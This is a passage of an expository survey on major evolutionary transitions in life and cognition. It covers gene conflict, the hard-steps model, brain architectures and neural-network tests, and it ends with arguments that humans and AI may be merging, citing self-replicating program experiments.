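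A cell might start with two fast-replicating genes and two slow ones, then grow until it has six fast genes and two slow ones. It then splits into two cells with four genes each. There are 70 ways to choose the four genes for the first cell. In 40 of them, each cell gets three fast genes and one slow one. In the other 30, one cell gets two of each, while its sister gets no slow genes and dies. The balanced cell grows faster than the rest and leaves more descendants, so selection among cells can restore the balance that selection within them upset. This works only if each cell contains few genes, comes from a single parent and does not exchange genes with others.

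Later arrangements suppress the competition more directly. Genes on the same chromosome are copied together, so none can be copied faster than its neighbours. In most species, offspring get their mitochondria from one parent, which prevents two different lines from competing inside the same cell. Animal bodies grow from a single fertilised egg, so their cells start out genetically identical. A skin cell that leaves no offspring of its own therefore still helps copies of its genes survive in the eggs or sperm. None of these arrangements is perfect. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) explains that cancer is selection among cells escaping the body's control.

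Insect colonies are harder to explain, because the workers are relatives rather than clones. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, uses a formula called Hamilton's rule. Selection favours helping to raise siblings, instead of having offspring, when

b × r(siblings) > c × r(offspring)

Here b is the number of extra siblings the helper raises, c is the number of offspring it gives up, and each r is the share of genes the helper has in common, through descent, with those siblings or offspring. If the parents mate only with each other, both values of r average one half. A helper that raises three extra siblings and gives up two offspring then gains 1.5 and loses 1. But if the mother takes a new mate for each brood, the helper shares only a quarter of its genes with the new siblings. Its gain falls to 0.75, which is less than the 1 it loses, so it would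 pass on more genes by leaving to have its own offspring.

Some conflict remains even in close families. Worker ants, bees and wasps can often lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Each worker is more closely related to her own sons than to the queen's sons. In some species the workers stop one another from breeding, which biologists call policing.

The biologist Jacobus Boomsma thinks this kind of conflict had little to do with how the transitions began. In his view, they began only where the two values of r were already equal, so there was no conflict to resolve, and policing came later. Bourke agrees about the first many-celled bodies but not about insects, because a daughter could gain by replacing the queen even when her parents were faithful to each other. He also points out that the first bodies were free of conflict partly because earlier transitions had brought selfish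 genes and mitochondria under control.

All these explanations depend on selection among wholes, which requires that the wholes already reproduce and differ from one another. Rainey suggests that the environment can provide this reproduction and variation at first, an idea he calls ecological scaffolding.

### Like and unlike partners

Relatedness cannot explain why a bacterium and an archaeon stayed together, since they shared no recent ancestor. In 1997 the biologist David Queller therefore divided the major transitions into two types. In a fraternal transition, similar units join or stay together, as cells do in an animal body and sisters do in an ant colony. In an egalitarian transition, different kinds of units join, as the two microbes did to form the complex cell.

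When units of the same kind join together, they benefit first from their numbers, since a larger group may feed or spread more effectively, and they specialise later. Units of different kinds bring different abilities from the start.

Fraternal and egalitarian groups also limit internal conflict differently. In a fraternal group, most members can give up reproduction because their relatives pass on the same genes. Partners of different kinds cannot do this. In a lichen, a partnership between a fungus and an alga, the fungus cannot produce algal cells, so the alga has to reproduce for the partnership to continue. Szathmáry concludes that egalitarian transitions depend on fair reproduction, with each partner's copying kept in step with the other's. A merger between people and machines would be egalitarian, so kinship could not keep its members cooperating.

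### Whether the list describes one kind of event

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry never claimed that every transition had every feature, and critics have asked what the transitions on their list have in common. Language is the clearest problem, because people who learned to speak could still have children without being part of a larger reproducing whole. The genetic code also changed how information was inherited, but it did not obviously create a new kind of individual. *Translating Research on Evolutionary Transitions Into the Teaching of Hierarchical Complexity* calls the major transitions a mixed collection of events with different causes.

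Szathmáry's 2015 revision keeps both kinds of change. He argues that evolution involves both how things multiply and what they inherit, and that it would be surprising if either one alone explained all its major achievements. He split each transition into phases in which the larger unit forms, stabilises and develops further. This let him treat chromosomes as part of the origin of cells, and sex as part of the origin of complex cells. Sex had already been a doubtful case, because mating pairs do not become parts of anything larger and do not give birth to mating pairs. He added plastids, the compartments where plants and algae photosynthesise, because complex cells acquired them in a separate and much later merger.

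Other biologists have replied by narrowing the subject to transitions in individuality, in which units that once reproduced alone become parts of a whole that selection acts on as a unit. The biologist Matthew Herron defined a major transition in 2021 as the emergence of a new population of such wholes. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, compare the resulting lists:

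| Origin of | 1995 list | Szathmáry, 2015 | Herron, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cells | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chromosomes | Yes | Within first cells | Yes |
| Genetic code | Yes | Yes | No |
| Complex cells | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | Yes | Within complex cells | No |
| Plastids | No | Yes | Yes |
| Many-celled organisms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Animal colonies with workers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human societies with language | Yes | Yes | No |

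Herron also includes some close partnerships between species, and animals such as the Portuguese man o' war, which consists of many joined bodies.

Szathmáry's revision makes the list tidier but keeps the mixture that critics objected to. Herron's definition removes that mixture but also excludes language, which matters more to the history of intelligence than almost anything else on the list. None of the lists includes nervous systems. Szathmáry mentions them only as an unsolved case, in which a new evolving system may arise inside an existing organism.

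Neither definition mentions intelligence, so an AI could surpass people at every mental task without meeting either one. It would have to change how information is stored and inherited to meet the broad definition, and reproduce as a new kind of individual, or become part of one, to meet the narrow one. Szathmáry thinks a major transition is under way if units that used to reproduce independently begin to join, gain from working together and inherit information in a new way.

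### Whether humans are already in a transition

Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood see those signs in human society. They argued in 2021 that humans are changing both how they inherit information, from genes to culture, and what counts as an individual, from persons to societies. The University of Maine's *UMaine researchers* (2021) summarises their case for culture. Genes pass only from two parents to a child, once a generation, whereas people can learn from anyone and revise what they have learned at any time. In later work, Waring and Wood argue that the change in inheritance is driving the change in individuality. They say culture now often solves a problem before genes can adapt to it, and the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes* gives eyeglasses as an example. According to Nautilus' *Has culture overtaken genes in human evolution*,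 they think societies could eventually become "superorganisms", and they propose ways to measure how far the change has gone.

Yohay Carmel, in *Human societal development*, looks for the same change in human societies over the past 12,000 years. He measures how large societies are, how specialised their members are, and how much members depend on one another to survive. All three have risen, though no human society has a separate breeding caste like ant queens. He also predicts that societies will exert increasing control over their members.

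*Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (Nejad Kourki, 2025) sets out the palaeobiologist Daniel McShea's reasons for doubting that human societies are larger individuals. A cell belongs to one body, but a person may belong to a family, a firm and a church with overlapping memberships. A muscle cell cannot become a nerve cell, while a baker can retrain as a driver. Parts of a larger individual usually become simpler, as mitochondria did, but people show little sign of this.

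McShea's remaining reason, and the most serious, is that societies seldom produce daughter societies. Selection builds complex adaptations when many individuals reproduce and their offspring vary, but societies mostly spread, as a clump of aspen trees does, or simply last. An empire that doubles its territory has not produced a second empire for selection to act on. Nejad Kourki thinks this rules out a human transition in individuality, though he allows that human history may contain major transitions of some other kind. He also doubts Carmel's prediction, because some of the earliest cities seem to have had little control from above.

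Some defenders avoid the problem by changing what counts as the new individual. Dinah Davison and Richard Michod propose that it is a group of traditions, such as the linked skills of making tools, hunting large animals and preparing meat. Nejad Kourki replies that traditions are more like an organism's traits than like organisms.

McShea admits that his judgement is impressionistic, since nobody has good figures for how often societies reproduce. Still, there is much better evidence that culture has become a powerful system of inheritance than that societies have become reproducing individuals. Szathmáry likewise does not think human groups are individuals in the way that beehives are, because their membership changes too quickly, but he keeps them on his list because of language and large-scale cooperation between unrelated people.

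### Whether the leaps were rare events

Bourke describes these leaps as gradual processes that look like sudden steps only when viewed over very long periods. Some have happened many times. By Szathmáry's count, multicellular life arose more than 20 times, although only plants, animals and fungi produced spectacular forms. Other leaps, such as the genetic code and the complex cell, seem to have happened only once.

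The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that at least one event on the way to humans must have been extremely unlikely. He noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's roughly 10-billion-year life, though he saw no reason why evolution and the ageing of a star should take similar amounts of time. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we would expect to find ourselves on a much younger planet. But if it usually needs far longer than a star lasts, most planets never produce it, and the few that do tend to produce it late.

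This became the "hard-steps" model. A hard step is an event that was necessary for humans to exist but unlikely to happen in the time available. If a planet needs n such steps in order, its chance of having completed them all by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. It follows that, among planets that finish before a deadline T, the average finishing time is

T × n / (n + 1)

With one hard step, the successful planets finish halfway to the deadline on average. With two steps they finish two-thirds of the way there, and with five, five-sixths. The steps also tend to be evenly spaced.

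Carter proposed one or two steps. Later models suggest that the Earth will become uninhabitable, at least for land plants, in 1 to 1.9 billion years, long before the Sun burns out. On those estimates, humans appeared 70 to 80 percent of the way through the Earth's habitable period, which fits a larger number of steps. Mills and colleagues find five popular candidates: the origins of life, of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, of complex cells, of animals and of *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest, much as Carter's model predicts.

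Only three of these five are major transitions. Mills and colleagues call it a category error to treat Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list as a list of hard steps, as some writers have. Naked mole-rat colonies, for example, are a product of a major transition that had nothing to do with human origins.

Their main objection is that an event can look unique without having been unlikely. The first lineage to make a leap may fill the available niche, so that later ones cannot establish themselves. Bacteria evolved ways to live on light at least twice, using different pigments. Modelling suggests that each kind is efficient in a way the other is not, so both survive, and together they leave no niche for a third. A leap can also destroy the conditions that made it possible. Life began in a world without oxygen, and photosynthesis later filled the air with it, so life could not easily begin that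 way again.

Other attempts may have succeeded for a while and left no trace. More than a billion years ago, complex cells acquired plastids directly from free-living bacteria, which led to more than 500,000 species of land plants. Biologists long believed this had happened only once, until they recognised that an amoeba, *Paulinella chromatophora*, had taken in a different photosynthetic bacterium 90 to 140 million years ago and was turning it into something very like a plastid. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly not know about them.

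Human intelligence may be a similar case. Crows and octopuses use tools, and Mills and colleagues suggest that other human species might have developed complex technology if ours had not displaced them. However, researchers still debate whether *Homo sapiens* caused the extinction of the Neanderthals.

They attribute the late arrival of humans to the slow rise of oxygen. The air contained almost no oxygen for about the first half of the Earth's history, and oxygen settled near its present level only after 91 percent of that history had passed. People need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's level to live somewhere permanently, and an open fire needs about 88 percent.

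The oxygen figures are strong evidence that humans could not have evolved in the first few billion years. They are weaker evidence about the earlier steps, since nobody knows how much oxygen the first animals needed. It is even harder to tell whether a step happened more than once, because the record would look the same if all the other examples had vanished. The rise of oxygen could also have been unlikely, in which case the hard step would be geological rather than biological.

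Mills and colleagues propose a test of the hard-steps model, which they do not claim to have refuted. If they are right, astronomers should find that oxygen-rich air is common on Earth-like planets that are old enough, whereas it should be rare if photosynthesis or the rise of oxygen was a hard step.

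## The cognitive view: each leap changes how brains learn and model the world

The biologists' lists leave out nervous systems, although much of the history of intelligence took place inside them, and other writers have drawn up separate lists for brains. Saberi (2025), in *How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?*, argues that changes in brains belong in a separate category, since a brain can change profoundly without producing a new unit that reproduces. Most of the brain lists rank animals by what they can do.

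### Three lists of abilities

The philosopher Daniel Dennett published one of the best-known lists in the 1990s. He held that all adaptive improvement comes from trial and error, and his "Tower of Generate and Test" sorts creatures by where the trials take place. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, describes its four levels:

- Darwinian creatures adapt only through natural selection, over generations.
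- Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, also try out actions during their own lives and repeat the ones that pay off.
- Popperian creatures try out actions in their heads first. The name comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that our theories can "die in our stead".
- Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, use language and other social tools to draw on what many individuals have found out.

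The Popperian level is close to what Turchin called control of associating.

In *Evolutionary transitions in learning and cognition*, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021) sort animals by how they learn. In the first stage, animals with simple nerve nets could learn to ignore a repeated harmless touch, or to react more strongly after a harmful one. Single cells can do this too, but nerves made it faster and more precise. Animals with a simple brain then gained limited associative learning, which links one simple cue to one response.

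The third stage is unlimited associative learning. An animal can now link events separated in time, build on what it has already learned, and learn about combinations of features. If it can tell apart ten colours, ten shapes and ten smells, it has 30 single features to learn about, but 1,000 combinations of a colour, a shape and a smell. The last two stages are imagination, which lets an animal choose among events that have not happened, and human culture based on symbols.

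Ginsburg and Jablonka also think that unlimited associative learning amounts to sentience. *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* (Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2020) treats it as a marker of the change from non-conscious to conscious life. According to *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a review of an earlier book by Ginsburg and Jablonka, they find it in all vertebrates, many arthropods (the group that includes insects and crabs) and some molluscs such as octopuses. They infer that consciousness evolved at least three times, beginning just over 500 million years ago. The list of learning abilities does not depend on whether an animal that learns in this way must also feel anything.

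Max Bennett, an independent researcher, follows only the line of descent that leads to humans. In *Five Breakthroughs* (2021), he attributes the changes in brains along this line to five new capabilities: steering, reinforcing, simulating, mentalizing (modelling minds) and speaking. He compares each step to the wiring of houses for electricity, where one new capability explains both the added cables and switches and people's sudden ability to read at night and talk to distant relatives. Bennett calls the scheme a first approximation, and later expanded it into a book, *A brief history of intelligence* (2023).

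The three lists match only roughly:

| What the animal can do | Dennett | Ginsburg and Jablonka | Bennett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond in inherited ways | Darwinian | | |
| React more or less strongly to a repeated event | | First animals with nerves | |
| Link simple cues | | Limited associative learning | Steering, in the first animals with a left and a right side |
| Learn complex behaviour from its results | Skinnerian | Unlimited associative learning | Reinforcing, in early vertebrates |
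| Try out actions in imagination | Popperian | Imagination | Simulating, in early mammals |
| Model its own mind and those of others | | | Mentalizing, in early primates |
| Use language | Gregorian | Symbols and culture | Speaking, in early humans |

### Finding food behind a fence

Suppose some fruit lies behind a long fence. An animal can smell the fruit, but to reach it, the animal must first walk away from the smell, towards one end of the fence.

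An animal that can only steer will not get around the fence unless it is lucky. It turns towards whatever smells good, so it ends up pressed against the fence, where every step towards the fence's end makes the smell weaker. If its ancestors lived among such obstacles for long enough, natural selection may have given it a tendency to follow edges. This is a Darwinian solution, and an animal born without the tendency cannot acquire it.

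By linking events, the animal may learn that the sight of the fence predicts the smell of fruit. But to learn what to do, it has to connect its own actions with their results.

An animal that learns by trial and error may wander round the end of the fence by accident and find the fruit. Next time, it will turn that way sooner. Bennett thinks early vertebrates learned from the difference between the reward they expected and the reward they got. If the animal expects two pieces of fruit and finds five, the three extra pieces make it more likely to repeat what it just did. If it expects five and finds five, it learns nothing. If it expects five and finds none, it learns to look elsewhere, so it can learn even from a reward that fails to appear. Bennett also thinks early vertebrates had a mental map, which would let the animal head for the end of the fence from a new starting point if it had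 been to that end before.

A mammal that can simulate its actions may get around a fence it has never seen. It stops, imagines going left and then right, and notices that the fence joins a wall on the right, so it goes left. Bennett traces this ability to the neocortex, the outer part of the mammalian brain. In his account, the neocortex supplies imagined experiences to the older trial-and-error system, which learns from them as it would from real ones and so did not have to evolve again.

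A monkey that can model minds might watch another monkey go round the fence, work out what it was after, and follow. It might also collect the fruit before it was hungry, because it could foresee being hungry later. A person can get the fruit without seeing the fence or watching anyone, if somebody tells them there is a gap behind the oak tree.

### Where the tower becomes a tree

Godfrey-Smith asks whether these abilities come in a fixed order. If they do, every animal with a later ability should also have the earlier ones.

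The first levels pass this test fairly well. Godfrey-Smith adds a level to Dennett's tower for animals that learn which events go together, and calls them Humean creatures after the philosopher David Hume. Researchers have found this kind of learning in most of the main animal groups, including in a nematode worm with only 302 nerve cells. They have found trial-and-error learning less widely, in animals such as bees, crabs and crickets. All the animals known to learn by trial and error can also link events.

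One likely reason is that linking events needs very little machinery. Suppose one nerve cell responds to food and can make a second cell trigger feeding, while a third responds to a bell but is connected to the second too weakly to have that effect. If the bell often rings just as food arrives, the weak connection can strengthen until the bell alone triggers feeding. Trial and error requires more, since the brain must also register whether an action turned out well and adjust its behaviour accordingly.

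The evidence has gaps. Researchers seldom publish failures to find an ability, so an animal that seems to lack one may never have had a fair test. Some specialists also doubt that experiments can cleanly separate the two kinds of learning.

After trial-and-error learning, the stages no longer follow a clear order. Godfrey-Smith considers an animal that sees wind shake a branch and fruit fall. A Humean creature could learn to look for fruit on windy days. A Skinnerian creature could learn to shake branches, but only after shaking one by chance. An animal that understands causes could realize at once that it could shake the branch itself. Researchers gave New Caledonian crows, which are skilled tool users, a puzzle box that posed a similar problem. The crows repeated actions that had earned them food but did not infer a new action from what they had seen, whereas two-year-old children did.

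Cognition has evolved differently in other animals. Bees that have learned to pick the larger of two shapes can apply the rule to new sizes, even when they must reject the shape closest in size to the one previously rewarded. Bees, and perhaps octopuses, seem to use mental maps. Stingrays and red-footed tortoises can imitate, although neither is known to be very social. So learning from others does not have to come after imagination, contrary to what Dennett's order suggests.

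Simple copying may not be an advance. Godfrey-Smith describes Alan Rogers's 1989 model, in which some animals learn by trial and error and others copy whatever behaviour is common. Copiers do well at first because they avoid the effort of learning. But as they spread, more of them copy other copiers, and when the environment changes they repeat behaviour that no longer works. The two types eventually reach a balance, and the population then does no better on average than one made up entirely of learners.

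An animal's place in the tower can also depend on how strictly one defines each level. Dennett sometimes counted fish as Popperian because they use information from their surroundings to choose which actions to try. Godfrey-Smith objects that even a Humean creature does this. If a Popperian creature has to test actions in its head, humans qualify, and some birds and mammals might.

### A dilemma for lists of abilities

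In *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (2023), the honeybee biologist Barron and the philosophers Halina and Klein accept that abilities such as imagination and language had enormous effects, but doubt that an ability can be a major transition.

If imagination helped the first animals that had it to find food, natural selection explains it in the same way as a thicker coat, and it needs no special category. But if it was useful only to later descendants, who used it to make elaborate plans, its usefulness to them cannot explain why it evolved. The problem is especially hard for language, which is very useful once everyone has it, because the first speaker would have had nobody to talk to.

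An ability could, however, be useful immediately and also make others possible later. The dilemma therefore doesn't rule out lists of abilities, but anyone proposing such a list has to explain separately why an ability first spread and why it mattered so much afterwards. Saberi thinks Ginsburg and Jablonka may be able to do this. In their account, animals improvise during their lives and keep what works, and selection later favours genes that make the successful behaviour easier. A crude form of a new kind of learning could then have been useful from the start. Saberi thinks this has to be judged on the evidence in each case.

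Barron and colleagues define a transition as a change in a nervous system's computational architecture (the basic operations, memory and routes of information available to it) that alters which abilities can evolve next. They focus mainly on the routes, including how one part of a brain directs another.

They model this on the biologists' account of chromosomes. Joining genes together may have spread because it reduced conflict between them, and only later allowed organisms to evolve complicated networks of genes. Similarly, a new arrangement of nerve cells could spread because it did an old job more efficiently, even if it gave the animals no new abilities at first.

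The nematode and the fruit fly illustrate the difference. In the nematode, information flows mostly one way, from the senses through the brain to the muscles, though some connections run backwards. In the fruit fly, information circulates through loops that join the brain's main regions, and signals from the parts that prepare movement return to influence earlier processing. Barron and colleagues distinguish the two architectures by this overall pattern.

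### The five architectures

**Decentralised.** Jellyfish and hydras (Turchin's example of the simple reflex) have a brainless net of nerve cells that links nearby senses to nearby muscles. Before nerves evolved, cells communicated through chemicals that spread slowly, so large bodies were hard to coordinate. Selection could have favoured a nerve net for its speed alone. Once the net existed, parts of it could specialise. The hydra has three separate networks. One makes it narrower, another pulls it into a ball, and the third stretches it out in response to light. Science in Public's *Five steps to a world of intelligent life*, the press release for the paper, adds that jellyfish can survive massive damage but are very bad at combining information.

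**Centralised.** In flatworms, nematodes and leeches, the senses send information to a brain, which sends commands to the body. This could have evolved because it saves connections, just as a telephone exchange saves wires. An animal with a brain can weigh information from different senses, learn to connect it, and make one decision for the whole body. Barron and colleagues think only a centralised system can run a complex body with limbs. However, damage to the brain can disable the whole animal, and information has to wait there to be processed.

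Insect brains are recurrent, meaning that the results of later processing return to earlier stages. Barron and colleagues suggest that this evolved because it saves nerve cells. If a task takes ten rounds of similar processing, a one-way network needs ten layers of cells, while a recurrent one can use the same layer ten times. The recurrent network takes longer but uses no energy maintaining nine extra layers.

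The same loops can keep a signal going after the event that caused it, giving an insect a short-term memory. It can then learn that two things are related even if they occur at different times. It can also allow for its own movements. When a fly turns, everything it sees appears to move the other way, and its brain uses a copy of the command to turn to cancel out that motion. Recurrent networks need more training than one-way networks before they work well.

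A **laminated** brain has several recurrent systems that work in parallel and influence one another, whether or not it has visible layers. Vertebrates have laminated brains, and Barron and colleagues think octopuses do too. In mammals, one set of loops helps to select a goal while another refines the movements needed to reach it. As the animal practises, control of those movements partly shifts from the cortex to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain.

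A laminated brain can use the same information for several purposes at once and follow events over short and long periods. It also has spare capacity. If several pathways contribute to one job, one of them can take on a second job without the animal losing the first. But two processes that need the same information at the same moment can interfere with each other.

**Reflective.** Humans can change how they process information to suit a task. Someone who keeps losing count of a pile of coins may decide to sort them into tens, and so learns a better method as well as the answer. Barron and colleagues define reflection as the ability to represent the brain's own flow of information and use that representation to change the flow. Language extends this ability, because one person's instructions can change how another does a task, and a group can divide up work too complex for any one member.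 Barron and colleagues take no position on whether reflection or language came first.

Their explanation is most detailed for the first three architectures. For lamination and reflection, they describe advantages but do not show how the first small steps could have saved energy. They admit that all such explanations are speculative, because brains don't fossilise, and aim only to show how the transitions could have happened. Saberi adds that what counts as efficient depends on how an animal lives, which they say little about.

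A new architecture tends to last because descendants come to rely on abilities that the old one could not support, and going back would mean losing those abilities. Learning also helps to preserve genetic variety. When the environment changes, a population that cannot learn may survive only through the few members with suitable genes, and it loses the genes of the rest. If most members can survive by changing their behaviour, more of that variety remains for selection to work on later.

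### Testing the idea on artificial networks

If a change in wiring can make new abilities possible, the effect should be visible in artificial neural networks, computer programs loosely based on nerve cells. *Comparing cognition across major transitions using the hierarchy of formal automata* (2024) used a standard ranking of abstract machines to compare architectures. In *Exploring Major Transitions in the Evolution of Biological Cognition* (2025), Voudouris, Barron and colleagues trained 800 networks to recognise whether strings of 12 letters followed a rule. The simplest rules restricted which letters could appear or stand next to each other, while in the hardest, each letter restricted which letter could come four places later.

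One-way networks saw all 12 letters at once. Recurrent networks moved along the string, usually seeing only part of it at a time, and kept a running memory. The most successful ones also had gates, which regulate how much of the past a network carries forward. After allowing for differences such as size, Voudouris and colleagues estimated how often each type was right:

| Rules | One-way networks | Recurrent networks with gates |
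|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 96.5% | 97.8% |
| Hardest | 92.8% | 96.5% |

Gated recurrent networks made over a third fewer errors on the simplest rules and about half as many on the hardest. This advantage is modest for something meant to resemble a major transition. Part of the reason may be that the strings were short and all the same length, which let even one-way networks handle rules that they could not have handled for strings of any length.

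Recurrent networks without gates did worse than one-way networks on most of the rules because they are harder to train. Voudouris and colleagues compare this difficulty to the barrier that makes an evolutionary transition rare. The result also suggests that feedback may have been of little use for learning until something else evolved to stabilise it. The experiment did not test Barron and colleagues' explanation that recurrence first spread because it saved energy.

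Laminated networks, which were divided into two parallel channels, did no better overall and slightly worse on the harder rules. Voudouris and colleagues suggest that lamination may need extra mechanisms for coordination, or may help only with other tasks, such as learning a song. Their version was also very simple, since the two channels did not interact until the final layer, whereas the parallel systems in a vertebrate brain influence one another throughout. The result is therefore weak evidence against lamination in animals, but it means the experiment supports only one of the five transitions, the step to recurrence.

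### Which objections remain

Barron and colleagues complain that lists of abilities favour whatever makes humans unusual. Bennett accepts that this is true of his own list, which he calls "intentionally anthropocentric". Unrelated animals often evolve similar abilities, so he does not claim that only mammals can imagine or that only vertebrates can learn from rewards. His list may still be a good history of the human brain, but someone who traced the ancestors of bees would choose different milestones. The list therefore cannot show that every intelligent system must pass through the same five steps.

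The five architectures are less open to this charge because Barron and colleagues describe them as a tree without humans at the top. A more complex brain isn't always an advantage. In the press release, Barron points out that a bee can fly and learn its way around as soon as its wings are dry, while he still gets lost walking home from the train. But the human brain is the only example of the reflective architecture, so it is difficult to tell how much of human ability comes from reflection rather than from language, culture or brain size.

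Another objection is that brains mostly changed gradually. Barron and colleagues agree and say that a transition does not have to be sudden. The nematode's few backward connections show that the boundary between centralised and recurrent brains is a matter of degree. A gradual change can still have large consequences, so this does not defeat the theory, but it is unclear how much feedback a brain needs before it counts as recurrent.

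The hardest objection to the theory is that differently built brains can have similar abilities. Bees have recurrent brains, yet they can learn abstract rules, use maps and copy one another, much as some animals with laminated brains do. Barron and colleagues reply that two animals may have similar abilities now but differ in what their descendants could evolve. That is consistent with their definition but difficult to check, because a lineage's potential becomes visible only if its descendants use it. Vertebrates and octopuses offer a possible test, because their ancestors separated early in animal history and so probably acquired laminated brains independently. If both then evolved similar abilities that their simpler relatives never did, that would be good evidence that architecture matters.

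### What the authors say about machines

Barron and colleagues wrote about animals, but they say the idea of a computational architecture could apply to other systems that process information. They also note that ordinary computers already have a form of reflection, because programs are stored as data and a program can therefore rewrite its own instructions, although few do.

Science in Public nevertheless reported in 2023 that, judging by this work, AI was still far from being counted alongside the five kinds of brain, but did not explain what AI lacked. In the same report, Barron said that people designing AI and autonomous machines could learn from simpler brains, such as those of worms. Templeton World Charity Foundation, which funded the research, presents the five architectures in *The 5 Portals of Cognitive Evolution with Andrew Barron* (2023) as a way to compare animal intelligence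 with robots and AI. Voudouris and colleagues conclude from their experiment that small structural changes can greatly expand what is possible in both artificial and natural systems.

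## The view that humans and AI are joining into a larger unit

Some writers think that people and AI may be starting to merge, much as the free-living ancestor of the mitochondrion merged with another cell. They care less about whether a machine can match human abilities by itself than about whether people and machines are becoming parts of something larger. An AI researcher, two evolutionary biologists and the followers of Turchin have each developed this idea, though they disagree about what the larger thing would be.

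### A series of partnerships

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, makes the broadest case for this view in Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his 2025 book on intelligence. He thinks intelligence grows when predictors combine. A predictor is anything that models its surroundings well enough to anticipate them. A partnership of predictors can model more than its members could alone, which helps it survive. Better predictors also learn faster, so each merger makes another more likely. He uses this to explain why the great leaps have come closer together, and credits Turchin with a very similar theory.

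Agüera y Arcas extends the biologists' list of transitions into recent history. Farming made people, animals and plants depend on one another. Cities added machines and a much finer division of labour. Coal-burning engines then gave society far more energy, as mitochondria had done for the cell. He compares electrical networks to the first nervous systems, because they coordinated activity over long distances.

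AI would continue this series. In his view, the electronics in a dam or a car do little more than a hydra's nerve net, and until the 2020s all complicated modelling happened in people's heads. He expects complex artificial predictors to outnumber people soon and to work far faster than nerves can.

Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI already exists, so he does not treat it as a future stage of this process. Earlier AI systems each learned one task, whereas a language model learns to predict text in general and can then attempt anything someone can describe to it, including tasks that were not in its training. He compares this change to the arrival of ENIAC, a general-purpose computer, in 1945, after a period of special-purpose machines. Computers have become vastly faster since then, but he regards that as a difference of degree. He uses "general" to mean the range of tasks a system can attempt, so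 a system that did many of them badly would still qualify, though not under definitions of AGI that require human-level ability.

He argues that people have already become parts of a larger whole because most of them would cope badly without it. The Pirahã, a people of the Amazon, can walk into the jungle with no tools and come out three days later with baskets of food. A weapon that destroyed electronic equipment would make no difference to them, but in the United States it would stop the water pumps, trucks and farms, and huge numbers of people would die. He thinks that city dwellers, like cells taken from a body, cannot survive alone.

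This is good evidence of dependence. But it doesn't meet the criterion he takes from Maynard Smith and Szathmáry, that the parts can replicate only as part of the whole, because a New Yorker who moves to a village can have children there. His argument about inheritance is stronger, since writing, schools and now language models store information and pass it on in new ways. His series therefore fits the broad definition of a major transition better than the narrow one.

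### Programs that begin to copy themselves

Agüera y Arcas also relies on a computer experiment in which, he says, mergers between programs show the same features as the major transitions. The experiment, reported in *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024), tested whether self-copying programs could arise from random ones. It started with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each a random string of 64 bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible values of a byte were instructions, such as to move along the string or to copy a byte from one place to another.

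In each round, or epoch, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single 128-byte program, and then separated the halves. The instructions could overwrite any part of the pair, so a program could change itself and its partner. Nobody scored the programs or rewarded copying.

Occasionally a program appeared that copied itself over its partner, whatever the partner contained. The number of copies could then keep doubling, and seventeen doublings would be enough to fill the soup. These copiers took over within 16,000 epochs in 40 percent of 1,000 runs.

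Agüera y Arcas and colleagues checked whether the initial random strings often included a copier by chance. If so, copiers should have spread quickly, but they had taken over only three of 1,000 runs after 128 epochs. That was enough time for a copier to spread, since one that the researchers wrote by hand and planted took over in 22 percent of runs. Copiers also still took over about half the runs when the researchers removed the usual low rate of random mutation and fixed the pattern of pairings. They concluded that copiers arose mainly because programs rewrote themselves and one another.

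Copiers do not arise in every programming language. In one very simple language, the shortest copier the researchers could write was 60 bytes long, and none appeared by itself. None appeared in a modified version either, although 25 bytes were enough for a copier there.

Two years later, some of the same researchers, including Agüera y Arcas, weakened the conclusion about interaction. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a test that detects a copier when it first appears, before it spreads. Interacting programs produced their first copier after an average of 5 million programs. The researchers then replaced interaction with chance, either by writing a new random program each time or by randomly changing about one byte in 100 in each round, close to the rate of change among interacting programs.

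| How they chose the random bytes | Programs needed, writing a new one each time | Programs needed, changing one byte in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 values equally likely | 29 million | 440 million |
| In the proportions that interacting programs write | 1.7 million | 19 million |
| Half of them instructions | 450,000 | 4.1 million |

Interaction was far better than blind chance. But when half of the random bytes were instructions, even gradual change found copiers slightly sooner than interaction did. This means, as Knierim and colleagues conclude, that interaction has no unusual power to find copiers. It does not mean that unaided chance would do as well, because people chose the proportion of instructions.

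They also tested whether copiers had to form in stages, through mergers of smaller pieces. When they cancelled any interaction that would have built on too many earlier mergers, copiers still appeared, though somewhat later if the limit was tight. But the copiers could no longer take over the soup. In this system, mergers help copiers spread but are not necessary for the first one to appear. Knierim and colleagues do not think that pairing programs is a good model of how living things recombine their genes. The experiment shows that copying can begin without a designer, but gives little support to the idea that new abilities come from partnerships.

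### How surroundings can make a group reproduce

Rainey, a biologist at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, starts from reproduction, the weakest part of Agüera y Arcas's case. Selection can shape groups only if they already reproduce, yet biologists normally explain a complicated ability like reproduction by selection. His solution is ecological scaffolding, in which outside conditions at first cause the groups to reproduce.

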